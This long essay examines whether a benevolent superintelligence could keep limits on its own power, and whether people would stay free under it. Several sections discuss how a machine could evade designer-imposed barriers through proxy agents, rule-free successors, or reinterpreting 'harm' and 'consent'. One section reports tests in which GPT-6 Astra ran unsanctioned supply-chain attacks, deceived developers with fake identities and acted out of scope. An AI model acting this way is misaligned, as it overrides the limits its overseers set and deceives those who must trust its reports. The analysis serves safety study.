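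Yudkowsky distinguishes giving people dangerous powers from failing to protect them from powers they develop themselves. Someone who spends decades learning to edit her own mind has time to find out what can go wrong. If a superintelligence gives her the same ability all at once, she can judge it only by the superintelligence's description. This makes the framing problem worse, because she has no experience to check the description against.

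The companion essay *Harmful Options* argues that an unwanted offer can do harm even when people decide correctly. *[SEQ RERUN] Harmful Options* summarizes some of its reasons, including that people are happier choosing a dessert from two than from fourteen, and that resisting temptation uses up mental energy. Later research has weakened both claims. A 2010 review of 50 experiments found that having more options had almost no effect on average, and a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found little evidence that using self-control depletes it. The essay's better point, which doesn't depend on either claim, is that a devil could make someone miserable by following him around with offers that he always refuses. Raz would probably agree, since one of his examples of a life without autonomy is a woman on an island who must spend every moment escaping a wild animal.

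A rule that the AI wait to be asked does little for Ines, though, because she asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, users had asked for Claude's verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", in nearly all the conversations where it might have replaced their value judgements. The people who ask for advice most often may also be the most influenced by it.

### Lots, second opinions and silence

The adviser could draw lots among the four honest openings. Ines would then have a 50% chance of choosing music, the same as if it had stayed silent, and nobody would have selected her career. But she wouldn't have gained any control, because if her choice depends on the opening, the lot decides it. The adviser could also influence the draw by deciding what goes into it. A pool with three versions of the opening about regrets and one about pay would give her a 65% chance of choosing music.

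It would be better to show her all four, with the predicted effect of each. She would learn that her preference changes with the order of the facts, which is a good reason to wait, or to spend a month in an engineering office before deciding. The adviser would aim to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest figures until she reached much the same decision whatever she read first. Even then, which career she settled on might depend on how the adviser had helped her.

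Several advisers could check one another, as long as they really differ. Three copies of one system would probably favour the same opening, and so might three separately built superintelligences that were all benevolent and agreed about what was good for her. If they disagreed and all tried to win, her decision might depend on which of them predicted her best. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that even if every side in a political campaign can use the best AI, the AI's suppliers gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. A singleton has no rival to give a second opinion of comparable quality.

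Finally, the adviser could refuse to answer some questions, such as which career to choose. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested language models for six behaviours, including this one. They gave 25 models 500 simulated requests in which users asked the model to make a major decision for them and said they would act on its answer. Another model scored the replies. The models averaged 39.2% of the available points for leaving the decision to the user. They typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended something anyway.

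Another set tested whether models respect unusual values. For example, a user might care a great deal about palindromes and face a choice where honouring that would cost money. The average score for not steering the user back towards conventional benefits was 42.1%. Of the five developers, Anthropic's models scored highest at leaving decisions to users (59.5%) but lowest at respecting unusual values (25.1%). xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% on the same two measures. So a model can leave decisions to users and still steer them towards conventional choices.

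The results come from single replies by models released up to 2025, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. People who rated a sample of the replies often disagreed. A superintelligence could presumably score 100% by following the scoring rules, and we still wouldn't know whether it was choosing its words for their effect.

An adviser that refuses to name a career can still steer Ines through the facts it supplies, but if it supplied none, she would be badly informed. As a compromise, she could ask specific questions and the adviser could answer each one briefly, in the order she asks, so that she decides what comes first. She can't ask about dangers she has never heard of, but before the adviser knows which career the warnings will count against, she could tell it which kinds of danger she always wants to hear about.

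## Whether the restraint would last

A superintelligence that limits itself for a year might still be running everything a century later. It could lose its limits when it changes itself, or keep them but interpret them more loosely over time. Rivals, or the people it serves, could also make the limits impossible to keep. A safeguard against one of these dangers may not protect against the others.

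### Would the machine keep its limits?

According to a well-known argument, a machine would keep whatever aims it started with. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the scores they use to compare outcomes, from modification. The transcript of a talk he gave that year, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a machine that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would later work against what it values now, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

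Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to keep them. He calls this goal-content integrity. The argument applies only to final goals, which the agent values for their own sake. An agent will routinely change its subgoals, which it pursues only as means, when it learns something new.

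Whether the argument protects restraint therefore depends on why the machine holds back.

| Why the machine holds back | Would it try to preserve the limit? |
|---|---|
| It values people's making their own decisions, for its own sake | Yes |
| It expects people's lives to go best if it holds back | Only while its forecasts say so |
| It doubts its own judgement | Only while the doubt lasts |
| Its designers added a barrier that its goals don't mention | No, and it may try to get around the barrier |

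Omohundro describes how a machine might get around barriers meant to stop it from improving itself. If its designers deny it access to its own code, it treats this as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it could build "proxy agents" to do the computations it can't bring itself to do. It could also run a second layer of software on top of the first and change only the second. The same reasoning applies to a barrier against interfering with people, if the machine has a goal that interfering would serve. A benevolent machine would have one, since it wants people to be well and could often make them better off by interfering.

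Even a limit that the machine values might not last. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might drop part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is likely to be worth, which might be true of a limit that hadn't applied for a thousand years. This seems a minor danger for a superintelligence with plenty of memory. A more serious danger is that other people may have preferences about the machine's goals. If most people wanted a machine that took charge of their lives, a machine that cared about their wishes would have some reason to become one.

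### Successors and helpers

A superintelligence would probably design better versions of itself. Suppose one aims to improve people's health and also follows a separate rule never to treat anyone who refuses. The best plan that respects refusals scores 80 for health, and the best plan of any kind scores 100. The rule stops the machine from carrying out the better plan itself. But if nothing forbids it to build a successor without the rule, it will compare possible successors by the health they would achieve and prefer one without the rule. The exact numbers don't matter, because removing a restriction never makes the best available plan worse.

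The result changes if the machine counts each overridden refusal as a loss. If those losses came to 30 under the unrestricted plan, the machine would score that plan at 70 and would build a successor that shared its view of refusals. But a big enough medical advance could still outweigh the losses, as it did for the woman offered 500 extra years. For a limit to last, the machine has to value it, and benefits must not be able to outweigh it.

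Designers could extend the rule to successors by forbidding the machine to build anything that would treat an unwilling patient. They would then have to decide how far the machine's responsibility extends. If it were responsible only for what it builds directly, it could build a second machine to build a third that treats unwilling patients, but holding it responsible for every distant consequence of its inventions might stop it from inventing anything.

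Delegation can also weaken restraint even when nobody is trying to evade it. A superintelligence that valued people's choices would still give routine work to simpler programs. For example, a program that books hospital appointments might learn that patients turn up more often when it offers them one time instead of five. The program has no way to account for the value of choice, so it starts offering only one. If millions of programs removed options this way, people could lose control of much of their daily lives while the superintelligence kept to its limits. To prevent this, the superintelligence would have to treat the actions of every system it sets up as its own.

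If a successor did lose the limit, it would protect its new goals and have no reason to restore the old ones. Omohundro expects machines to think very carefully before they modify themselves, because a subtle change in their goals could affect everything they do afterwards. A competent machine that valued its restraint would therefore rarely lose it by mistake. Goal preservation is a strong reason to expect restraint to last in such a machine, but not a reason to expect a limit that the designers merely added on to last.

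### How "harm", "emergency" and "consent" can widen

A machine can do more and more under the same rule. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. A machine instructed to prevent "harm" may be similarly unsure what the word covers. It could treat a broader reading as a discovery about what the word had always meant, so trying to preserve its goals wouldn't stop it from adopting that reading.

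People often widen the meaning of such words. Nick Haslam argued in "Concept Creep" (2016) that psychologists had stretched terms such as "trauma" and "bullying" to cover milder and new kinds of cases. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people picked out blue dots from a series that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple ones blue. They likewise widened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rare.

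A superintelligence needn't share the human habit of widening the meaning of "harm" as serious harms become rarer, but it would pick up the habit if it kept updating its definition to match how people use the word. If people began to describe insults as serious harm once it had prevented all murders, it would start preventing insults too.

The meaning of "emergency" can widen through precedent. Suppose the designers rate disasters from 0 to 100 and give the machine examples that all score at least 90. The machine treats a new case as an emergency if it is within two points of the mildest case it has already accepted. Each decision looks consistent with the one before, but the threshold could fall to 50 after 20 cases. If the machine compared every case with the original examples instead, the threshold would never fall below 88. Emergencies can also last for decades. President Carter declared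 a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later.

Consent usually means that a person has said yes, but it is sometimes presumed. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, and since 2020 the law in England has presumed that most adults consent to donating their organs unless they opt out. Both practices are defensible. But a superintelligence could predict what almost anyone would say about almost anything, and if a reliable forecast counted as consent, it would never have to ask. Outcomes would still depend on what people would have chosen, but people would no longer do the choosing and would have no occasion to notice a wrong forecast.

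### A fixed text or an interpreter

Designers could try to stop the widening by fixing the meaning of the text, but fixed meanings go out of date. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that police who tapped telephone lines without entering anyone's property had not carried out a search. It abandoned that view in 1967. A text written today might similarly fail to cover a machine that could infer people's thoughts from how they walked.

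Whoever interprets a rule can fill its gaps, but can also use that discretion to extend the powers it grants. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court decided that this covered wheat a farmer grew to use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A superintelligence could find a similar connection between nearly any private act and something it had permission to prevent.

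A superintelligence that interpreted the limits on its own power would be judging its own case, and it could out-argue any human reviewer. By contrast, higher courts can overrule human judges, legislators can rewrite the law, and judges eventually retire.

One compromise would let the machine interpret its limits more strictly on its own but require people's agreement before it interpreted them more loosely. This would work well for deciding what counts as an emergency, but less well where protecting one person means controlling another. For example, if the machine decided that a simulated mind counted as a person, it would protect that mind but also claim the right to inspect someone's computer.

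In the Daoist model in *Humble Superintelligence*, the machine would hold back because it appreciated letting things be, rather than because a text or a court required it to. Schwitzgebel bases this on his reading that the ancient Daoists thought no finite set of rules could capture the world. An unsigned comment on the essay, apparently a second one from Jared Harris, calls this path dangerous. It argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could quite plausibly see people as a nature lover sees wild animals, which would give it almost unlimited licence to experiment on or "manage" them.

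The history of nature reserves supports the objection. Hunters and rangers had killed the last wolves in Yellowstone National Park by the late 1920s. Rangers then spent decades shooting elk because there were too many, and in 1995 the park brought wolves back. Each policy followed the managers' current idea of what the park ought to be like. A machine that loved human society for its wildness might likewise start to remove whatever it considered unnatural. The comment's preferred alternative is a machine that belongs to society and has to treat people as ends in themselves. People could then dispute its idea of what is natural.

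### Rivals that don't hold back

A restrained superintelligence may exist alongside others that aren't restrained. Suppose two regions start with equal output, and one grows by 3% a year under a restrained machine while the other grows by 30% under a machine that does everything it can. After *t* years, the faster region produces (1.30/1.03)^*t* times as much as the slower one.

| Years | Faster region's output compared with the restrained region's | Restrained region's share of their combined output |
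|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 50% |
| 5 | 3.2 times | 24% |
| 10 | 10.3 times | 9% |
| 20 | 105 times | 0.9% |

Even if the restrained region began with ten times the other region's output, it would lose its lead in just under ten years.

These growth rates are only illustrations. In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson used 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth from AI, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence could achieve it or how much restraint would slow growth. The outcome depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the restrained region grew at 25% a year and its neighbour at 30%, the neighbour would produce only about 1.5 times as much after ten years.

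The region could keep its restraint despite being poorer. If defence is easier than attack, it might survive indefinitely with 1% of the world's output. But if safety depends on military spending, then after ten years the region would have to spend about 20% of its output to match a rival that spent 2%, and after twenty years even its entire output wouldn't be enough. Japan's rulers tightly restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, but they began to give way in 1854, the year after American warships arrived.

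Rivals could also take advantage of the restraint. A rival that knew the machine would never override a voter could bribe the voters. The machine could lose the region this way without being irrational. Omohundro points out that competitors have an incentive to find and exploit one another's irrationalities, but by his definition a system is exploited only if it gives up resources without getting anything it values in return. This machine gets the voters' freedom, which it values.

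### People who ask for more

People could end the restraint themselves. During a recession, voters might ask the superintelligence to set interest rates. If that went well, they might give it control of the national budget, then the schools. Each vote would transfer one task that the superintelligence did better. After a generation, elected officials might have almost nothing left to decide, even though nobody had voted to give up self-government.

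If people ask the machine to take over some of their decisions, refusing overrules a choice they have made, but accepting leaves them with fewer decisions to make. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people shouldn't be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. His argument supports refusing a request to take over permanently. It is much weaker against a request to set interest rates for five years, so the machine could accept limited tasks for limited periods and insist that officials keep practising those tasks.

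A rich neighbour would strengthen demand for help, but it would also give dissatisfied people somewhere to go. If 2% of the restrained region's residents left each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone after about 34 years. Most of those who left would probably care little about restraint, so the remaining voters would support it more firmly. Restraint might then survive as the way of life of a shrinking minority.

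### A singleton, treaties and amendment rules

If the only superintelligence were a restrained one, no rival could outproduce it. To stay the only one, it would have to prevent anyone from building another, as the gatekeeper does. People might also ask for less if they had no faster-growing neighbour to envy. But the superintelligence could still interpret its rules more broadly, and no outside power could object.

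Several superintelligences could instead agree to hold back. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could make keeping commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Because agents tend to preserve their final goals, this would help keep the agreement in force. Omohundro describes a related idea, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could add a desire for retribution to its goals, even when acting on it would harm the agent, and show this to the others as a deterrent.

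Inspection might not have to catch most violations. If a machine gained 10 units by breaking the treaty unnoticed and lost 50 when the others caught it, it would lose on average by cheating once they caught more than one violation in six. But they would have to inspect everything each machine had built, because a machine with sincerely restrained goals could have left an unrestrained helper running. Retribution might also hurt people who had no say in the violation, which makes it awkward for a benevolent machine. And if the machines were the only parties to the treaty, they could agree to loosen it without asking anyone else.

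Requiring human consent for amendments would close that gap. Sweden changes its constitution only after parliament has passed the same proposal twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for a superintelligence would stop voters from giving it permanent new powers in a panic. However, a persuasive machine could influence both votes. It could also avoid the procedure by reinterpreting its limits, much as the US Supreme Court extended the power of Congress in 1942 without any change to the Constitution's text. The rule would therefore have to cover reinterpretations too.

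The machine would also have to value the rule for its own sake, or it would treat the rule as another obstacle to get around. The most durable of these protections seems to be a final goal of loosening its limits only with people's considered agreement. That goal would be little help against a rival with a hundred times the resources, and people could still agree to loosen every limit.

### Tests of current systems

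AI developers already test whether their systems stay within scope, meaning the tasks and computers they have permission to work on. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these attacks, the model put malicious code into software that other people relied on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented fake identities to deceive developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

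When Astra asked for permission, it often received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. A superintelligence that limits itself could use similar reasoning to widen what it counts as "consent" and "harm".

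OpenAI had reported the opposite trend. In its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope. Both findings could be correct, since the tests were different. But OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

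These results are weak evidence about a benevolent superintelligence. AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. GPT-5.5, which went through a smaller set of tests, may have completed no attacks because it lacked the skill. More importantly, nobody has shown that any of these models values people's agency for its own sake, so their failures may mean only that developers don't yet know how to instil restraint. The tests also compared different models on single tasks. To learn whether restraint lasts, researchers would have to follow one machine that has it through years of self-modification and changing demands.

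## Freedom that depends on a superior's permission

Even if a superintelligence limited itself forever so that people could run their own lives, some philosophers would call those people unfree, because they could live as they liked only while the machine allowed it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, compares them to the pets of kind owners. His argument relies on an account of freedom that Philip Pettit developed from Roman ideas about slavery.

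### Freedom as the absence of a master

A slave whose master never gives him orders can choose his own work and come and go as he pleases, but his master could start whipping him tomorrow without breaking any law. Roman republicans thought such a slave was unfree even when nobody interfered with him. Pettit calls this condition domination. By his 1997 definition, which Sparrow quotes, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in choices the other could make.

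The definition refers to a capacity, so power counts even if no one uses it. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* gives the example of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. People who walk through still depend on the doorkeeper's will.

Interference is arbitrary, in the republican sense, if nothing forces the person interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* repeats Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for the keys that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Similarly, a government can enforce laws without dominating its citizens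 if they share equally in controlling it.

That control requires ways to contest what the government does, which for Pettit include courts, independent media, street protest and elections. He also wants officials to justify their decisions by considerations that everyone accepts as relevant. People who lose a political dispute should then have reason to think they had bad luck, rather than that someone hostile or indifferent to them was in charge.

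Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for relations between individuals. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that unequal power produces. Because the test depends on whether they have such a reason rather than on how they feel, a defiant slave still fails it, while someone who is merely timid can pass.

### Sparrow's argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow thinks this would be terrible luck, however kind the computers were. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates the argument in numbered steps. With Sparrow's point about removing the machine added, it runs roughly as follows:

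1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will and they can't check its power.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
5. People couldn't check its power or remove it.
6. It would therefore dominate them, even if it never interfered.
7. So people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

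Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so people under a machine that interfered only for their good would not be free unless they could resist it. The machine could instead ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service does, and Sparrow agrees that AI can often help people achieve their own goals this way. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to justify themselves and citizens can stop rulers who fail to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing them. People might be unable to overthrow a superintelligence even if it listened to everyone.

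Designers might also try to build a machine that never wants to act against people. Sparrow replies that such a machine could still do so. He accepts that people would be free if the machine were designed to be unable to want to act against them, but he has three doubts. The machine might not be a genuine agent, people probably couldn't impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own idea of them. Luck answers the first doubt by pointing out that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. The other two doubts are about whether people could build the machine well, so they don't show that people would be unfree if it worked.

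Sparrow also thinks people would fail the eyeball test with a superintelligence, since they would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners. That is plausible if its goodwill might run out. But if people knew that flattery had no effect on it and that it would never turn against them, they would have little reason for fear or deference, and could pass the test even though the machine still dominated them by Pettit's definition.

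A machine that acts once and deletes every copy of itself largely avoids the objection. It dominates people while it works, but afterwards nobody has that power over them unless it leaves an enforcer behind.

### When nobody actually interferes

The best-known rival to Pettit's account comes from Isaiah Berlin, who thought people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their options. Thomas Hobbes required even less, holding that people are free if nothing prevents them from doing what they want. The table applies all three accounts, as Pettit interprets them, to a single choice.

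| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could block your journey but never would | Free | Free | Unfree |
| It blocks a journey you don't want to make | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| A government that you control equally with other citizens bans a journey you want to make | Unfree | Unfree | Free |

Berlin objected to views like Hobbes's because they imply that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Republicans object similarly to Berlin's view, which implies that a slave becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. They also cite colonies that their empire mostly leaves alone. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the English could make the American colonists pay one penny, "they may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

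Agency depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently, while domination, in Pettit's sense, depends on what would have happened if the machine had wanted something different. If the machine would accept any result of a town's vote, the town has agency but is still unfree by Pettit's test. Sparrow's argument therefore shows that people may want more than agency, not that restraint fails to protect it.

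Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is just an obscure name for security from interference. Suppose a democracy wrongly imprisons one person in 10,000 each year, while a superintelligence wrongly interferes with one in a billion. If security is all that matters, people are much freer under the superintelligence. Republicans reply that the aim is to make a ruler "less of a master" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), not a better person. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) give probability a role, but they want institutions to make non-domination itself as probable as possible. A superintelligence's excellent record of leaving people alone wouldn't count as non-domination, because people would still have no protection if it changed its mind.

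This reply is convincing about human masters, since their kindness is unreliable and many people abuse power. It is less convincing about a superintelligence that would certainly never abuse its power, because people would then need no protection from abuse. The remaining complaint is about status. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who challenged the republican account in 2023, is mainly concerned with people's claims not to be inferior to others. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) responds to him and restates the traditional view that any degree of domination reduces freedom. If the complaint is about inferiority, it may matter whether the machine is the kind of being that can rank above anyone. That would be another reason to make it nonsentient, as Yudkowsky suggested.

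### Would the argument count against God?

Luck objects that Sparrow's premises would also imply that we shouldn't want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as an agent who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly free. Such a God would also be perfectly good, because God would know which action was best and no irrational influence could stop God from choosing it. This God might never have intervened in the world but would be able to.

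Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence. God might consult people, but they couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Neither God's goodness nor a machine's friendliness removes the power to interfere. Anyone who wants a perfectly good God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck proposes changing the first to the claim that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons.

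Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, technology from a friendly superintelligence makes people so decadent that they decide to attack any alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates people.

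The other support comes from parenting. Anca Gheaus argues that children would lose adequate care and intimacy if their parents had no power to interfere arbitrarily, so parents should have such power but dominate their children as little as possible. Luck likewise wants people to have "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something can still interfere when it should. Even then, the interference has to do enough good to justify the loss of freedom. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette does, but stopping a slightly harsh scolding doesn't.

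The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he didn't want there to be a God, so he could comfortably accept Sparrow's premises. Building a superintelligence also differs from hoping that God exists, because the builders would be choosing a master for everyone else.

Even people who want God to exist could agree with Sparrow that they would lose some freedom if he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about families. A family can be good for a child overall even if the parents' power is a drawback, and children's rights were an improvement because they reduced that power. Luck's argument shows that domination can be worth accepting, not that it has no drawbacks. Step 7 therefore needs the further premise that the lost freedom matters more than everything the machine provides. Sparrow doesn't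 fully commit to this. He says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" and allows that there might be circumstances where people should agree to become an AI's pets.

The two futures also justify less power than a superintelligence would have. They give a reason to let something stop people from committing atrocities, but a superintelligence could interfere in marriages and careers as well. But they are a problem for anyone who wants people to control the machine, because in Luck's story people would have used that control to attack the aliens.

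### A human veto

If people could stop the machine whenever they wanted, step 5 would be false. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional role that human institutions could suspend or dissolve, and would have to renew periodically. Rost thinks the superintelligence would still dominate people, because a formal power to override it is worth little if people can't use that power in practice.

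Rost considers three ways a superintelligence might remain correctable. It could value accepting correction, its architecture could make evasion impossible, or it could be too weak to evade correction. The first depends on solving alignment, nobody has shown how to do the second for a superintelligence, and the third contradicts the assumption that the machine is superintelligent. He leaves open a fourth, in which the machine chooses to accept correction because it governs better when people trust it. Even if alignment were solved, neither the first nor the fourth would satisfy Pettit, because the veto would work only if the machine chose to respect it, so people would have the veto by permission too.

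Human governments also depend partly on powerful people choosing to obey the rules. Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. But other Romans could have punished him if he had stayed in office. He would also have needed many of them to help him keep power, whereas a superintelligence might not need anyone's help.

People would also have to know when to use the veto. Rost compares the machine to a central bank. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but it still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. Because these checks work independently, three that each failed 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 1,000 cases. With a superintelligence, all three would depend on whether people could judge its performance, so they might fail together as often as once in ten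 cases. A machine that shut down unless people renewed its term would stop without anyone having to detect a failure, but it might persuade people to renew.

Giving people a working veto raises a further problem. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. For example, if some patients needed the superintelligence to stay alive, they would live only by permission of whoever could switch it off. Pettit replies that enough people would unite only over complaints against the government. This seems plausible for a revolt that needs millions of people, but not for a switch that a few officials could press.

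### Several machines instead of one

Rost analyses only the case of a single superintelligence, but he suggests that any workable arrangement would need several to check one another. If their abilities were similar, each could understand and contest what the others did, even if people couldn't.

People whose freedom depends on the permission of superintelligent systems would be in the position of a small country among great powers. Five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. The guarantee held during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, but Germany broke it in 1914. Britain went to war in response, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years. Having several guarantors made an invasion riskier, but Belgium couldn't control what any guarantor did.

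Several superintelligences might protect people well against any one of them but leave people at the mercy of whatever they all agreed on. To gain some control, people could have one machine act as their lawyer against the others, and dismiss it if it served them badly. But clients often can't tell whether a human lawyer has done a good job, and judging a superintelligence would be much harder. Dividing power among superintelligences can therefore still protect people despite the gap in ability, but it doesn't give them the control that Pettit requires.

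### Limits that people can check

People wouldn't need to enforce a limit themselves if they could verify that the machine couldn't break it. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from people, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they couldn't follow even with full access to it. Checking a limit might not require following all the machine's reasoning. People can check a completed sudoku even if they couldn't have solved it. They might similarly be able to check a proof that the machine's design rules out certain acts, even if they couldn't understand its views on economics.

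They would also need to know that the proof described the machine that was running and ruled out every kind of interference they cared about. Nobody has such a proof for an advanced AI. According to Rost, current methods for looking inside AI models can pick out individual features but can't explain decisions. Still, verified limits have the best chance of working despite the gap in ability, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it.

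They could also answer Sparrow more fully than the other remedies, because Pettit thinks only agents can dominate. A mountain can block your way, but it can't dominate you. Yudkowsky thought it made only a psychological difference whether an intelligent Sysop or an altered law of physics prevented violence. On Pettit's account, it could also affect people's freedom. If an enforcer provably could only apply fixed rules, people wouldn't depend on its goodwill, just as they wouldn't with a law of physics.

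People would still lose the options the rules blocked, and if nobody could change the rules, they would have to live with the makers' mistakes. They would have more control if the enforcer could change its rules, but only when they told it to through a fair procedure. The enforcer would then be like Bob, who can refuse Andrea a drink tonight because she told him to.

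## What restraint costs

Even if people could set and check a superintelligence's limits, they would still have to decide how much harm those limits should allow. About 63 million people died in 2025, or two every second, according to Our World in Data's regularly updated page *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). Projections in *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, imply about 64 million deaths in 2026. A superintelligence that could cure disease and reverse ageing could presumably prevent most of these deaths. If it held back, it might also fail to stop cruelty, make discoveries, use resources or notice some dangers.

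### Deaths under each design

The table estimates how many people would still die under different designs in a year like 2025. It assumes that the superintelligence could prevent any death, including from old age, and that the world is otherwise unchanged.

| Design | Deaths left in the first year | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian against extinction only | 63 million | Nothing threatens extinction that year |
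| Gatekeeper | 63 million | It blocks only rival superintelligences |
| Rules against violence, with no other help | 62.3 million | It stops every killing |
| Humble superintelligence | 60 million | It extends its help to another 5% of people each year |
| Machine that ends deaths before age five, then leaves | 58 million | Its cures keep working without it |
| Protector god | 57 million | It can hide one rescue for every ten deaths |
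| Rules against violence, with cures on request | 1.3 to 6.9 million | 1% to 10% of people decline, parents ask for their children, and no suicides are prevented |

The estimate that violence causes about 1% of all deaths combines two counts. The United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, or about 420,000 deaths. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Some killings may appear in both counts.

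Nobody knows how many people would decline a cure for ageing, so the range in the last row is a guess. Each percentage point of refusals would add about 600,000 deaths a year. The row also includes the 720,000 suicides a year that WHO's *Suicide data* reports. Including all of them is probably too pessimistic, since many suicidal people would accept help.

The figure for the protector god is also a guess. WHO found that only about a third of deaths in 2023 were reported with a cause, so a hidden helper could save many people without leaving a suspicious pattern in the records. It could save the most people where records are worst, including in many poor countries.

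The humble superintelligence would eventually reach everyone, but this would take twenty years, and about 600 million people would die in that time. Its caution might still be worthwhile if it prevented a mistake that would have killed more people.

Offering cures makes the largest difference in the table. If a superintelligence enforced rules that stopped every murder and war but gave no medical help, nearly as many people would die as if it did nothing.

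### Costs that death counts miss

Violence causes much more suffering than its share of deaths suggests. Wars and persecution had forced 117 million people from their homes by June 2025, according to the United Nations. Uppsala University attributes about 76,500 of the deaths in 2025 to one-sided violence, in which armed groups or governments attack civilians. Many of these victims died in massacres after a paramilitary alliance took the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

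Some cruelty happens in private, where a restrained superintelligence might be least willing to look. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) estimates that women made up 20% of homicide victims in 2024, and that partners or relatives killed almost 60% of those women, or about 50,000 a year. A superintelligence that never looked inside homes would protect families' privacy but would miss many of these killings until it was too late.

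A machine that watches less also misses more dangers that could affect everyone. Suppose a group needs three years to build a biological weapon in secret, and the machine inspects a random tenth of all laboratories each year. The chance that it never visits the group's laboratory is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it inspected half each year, the chance would fall to 12.5%, but it would intrude on five times as many harmless researchers.

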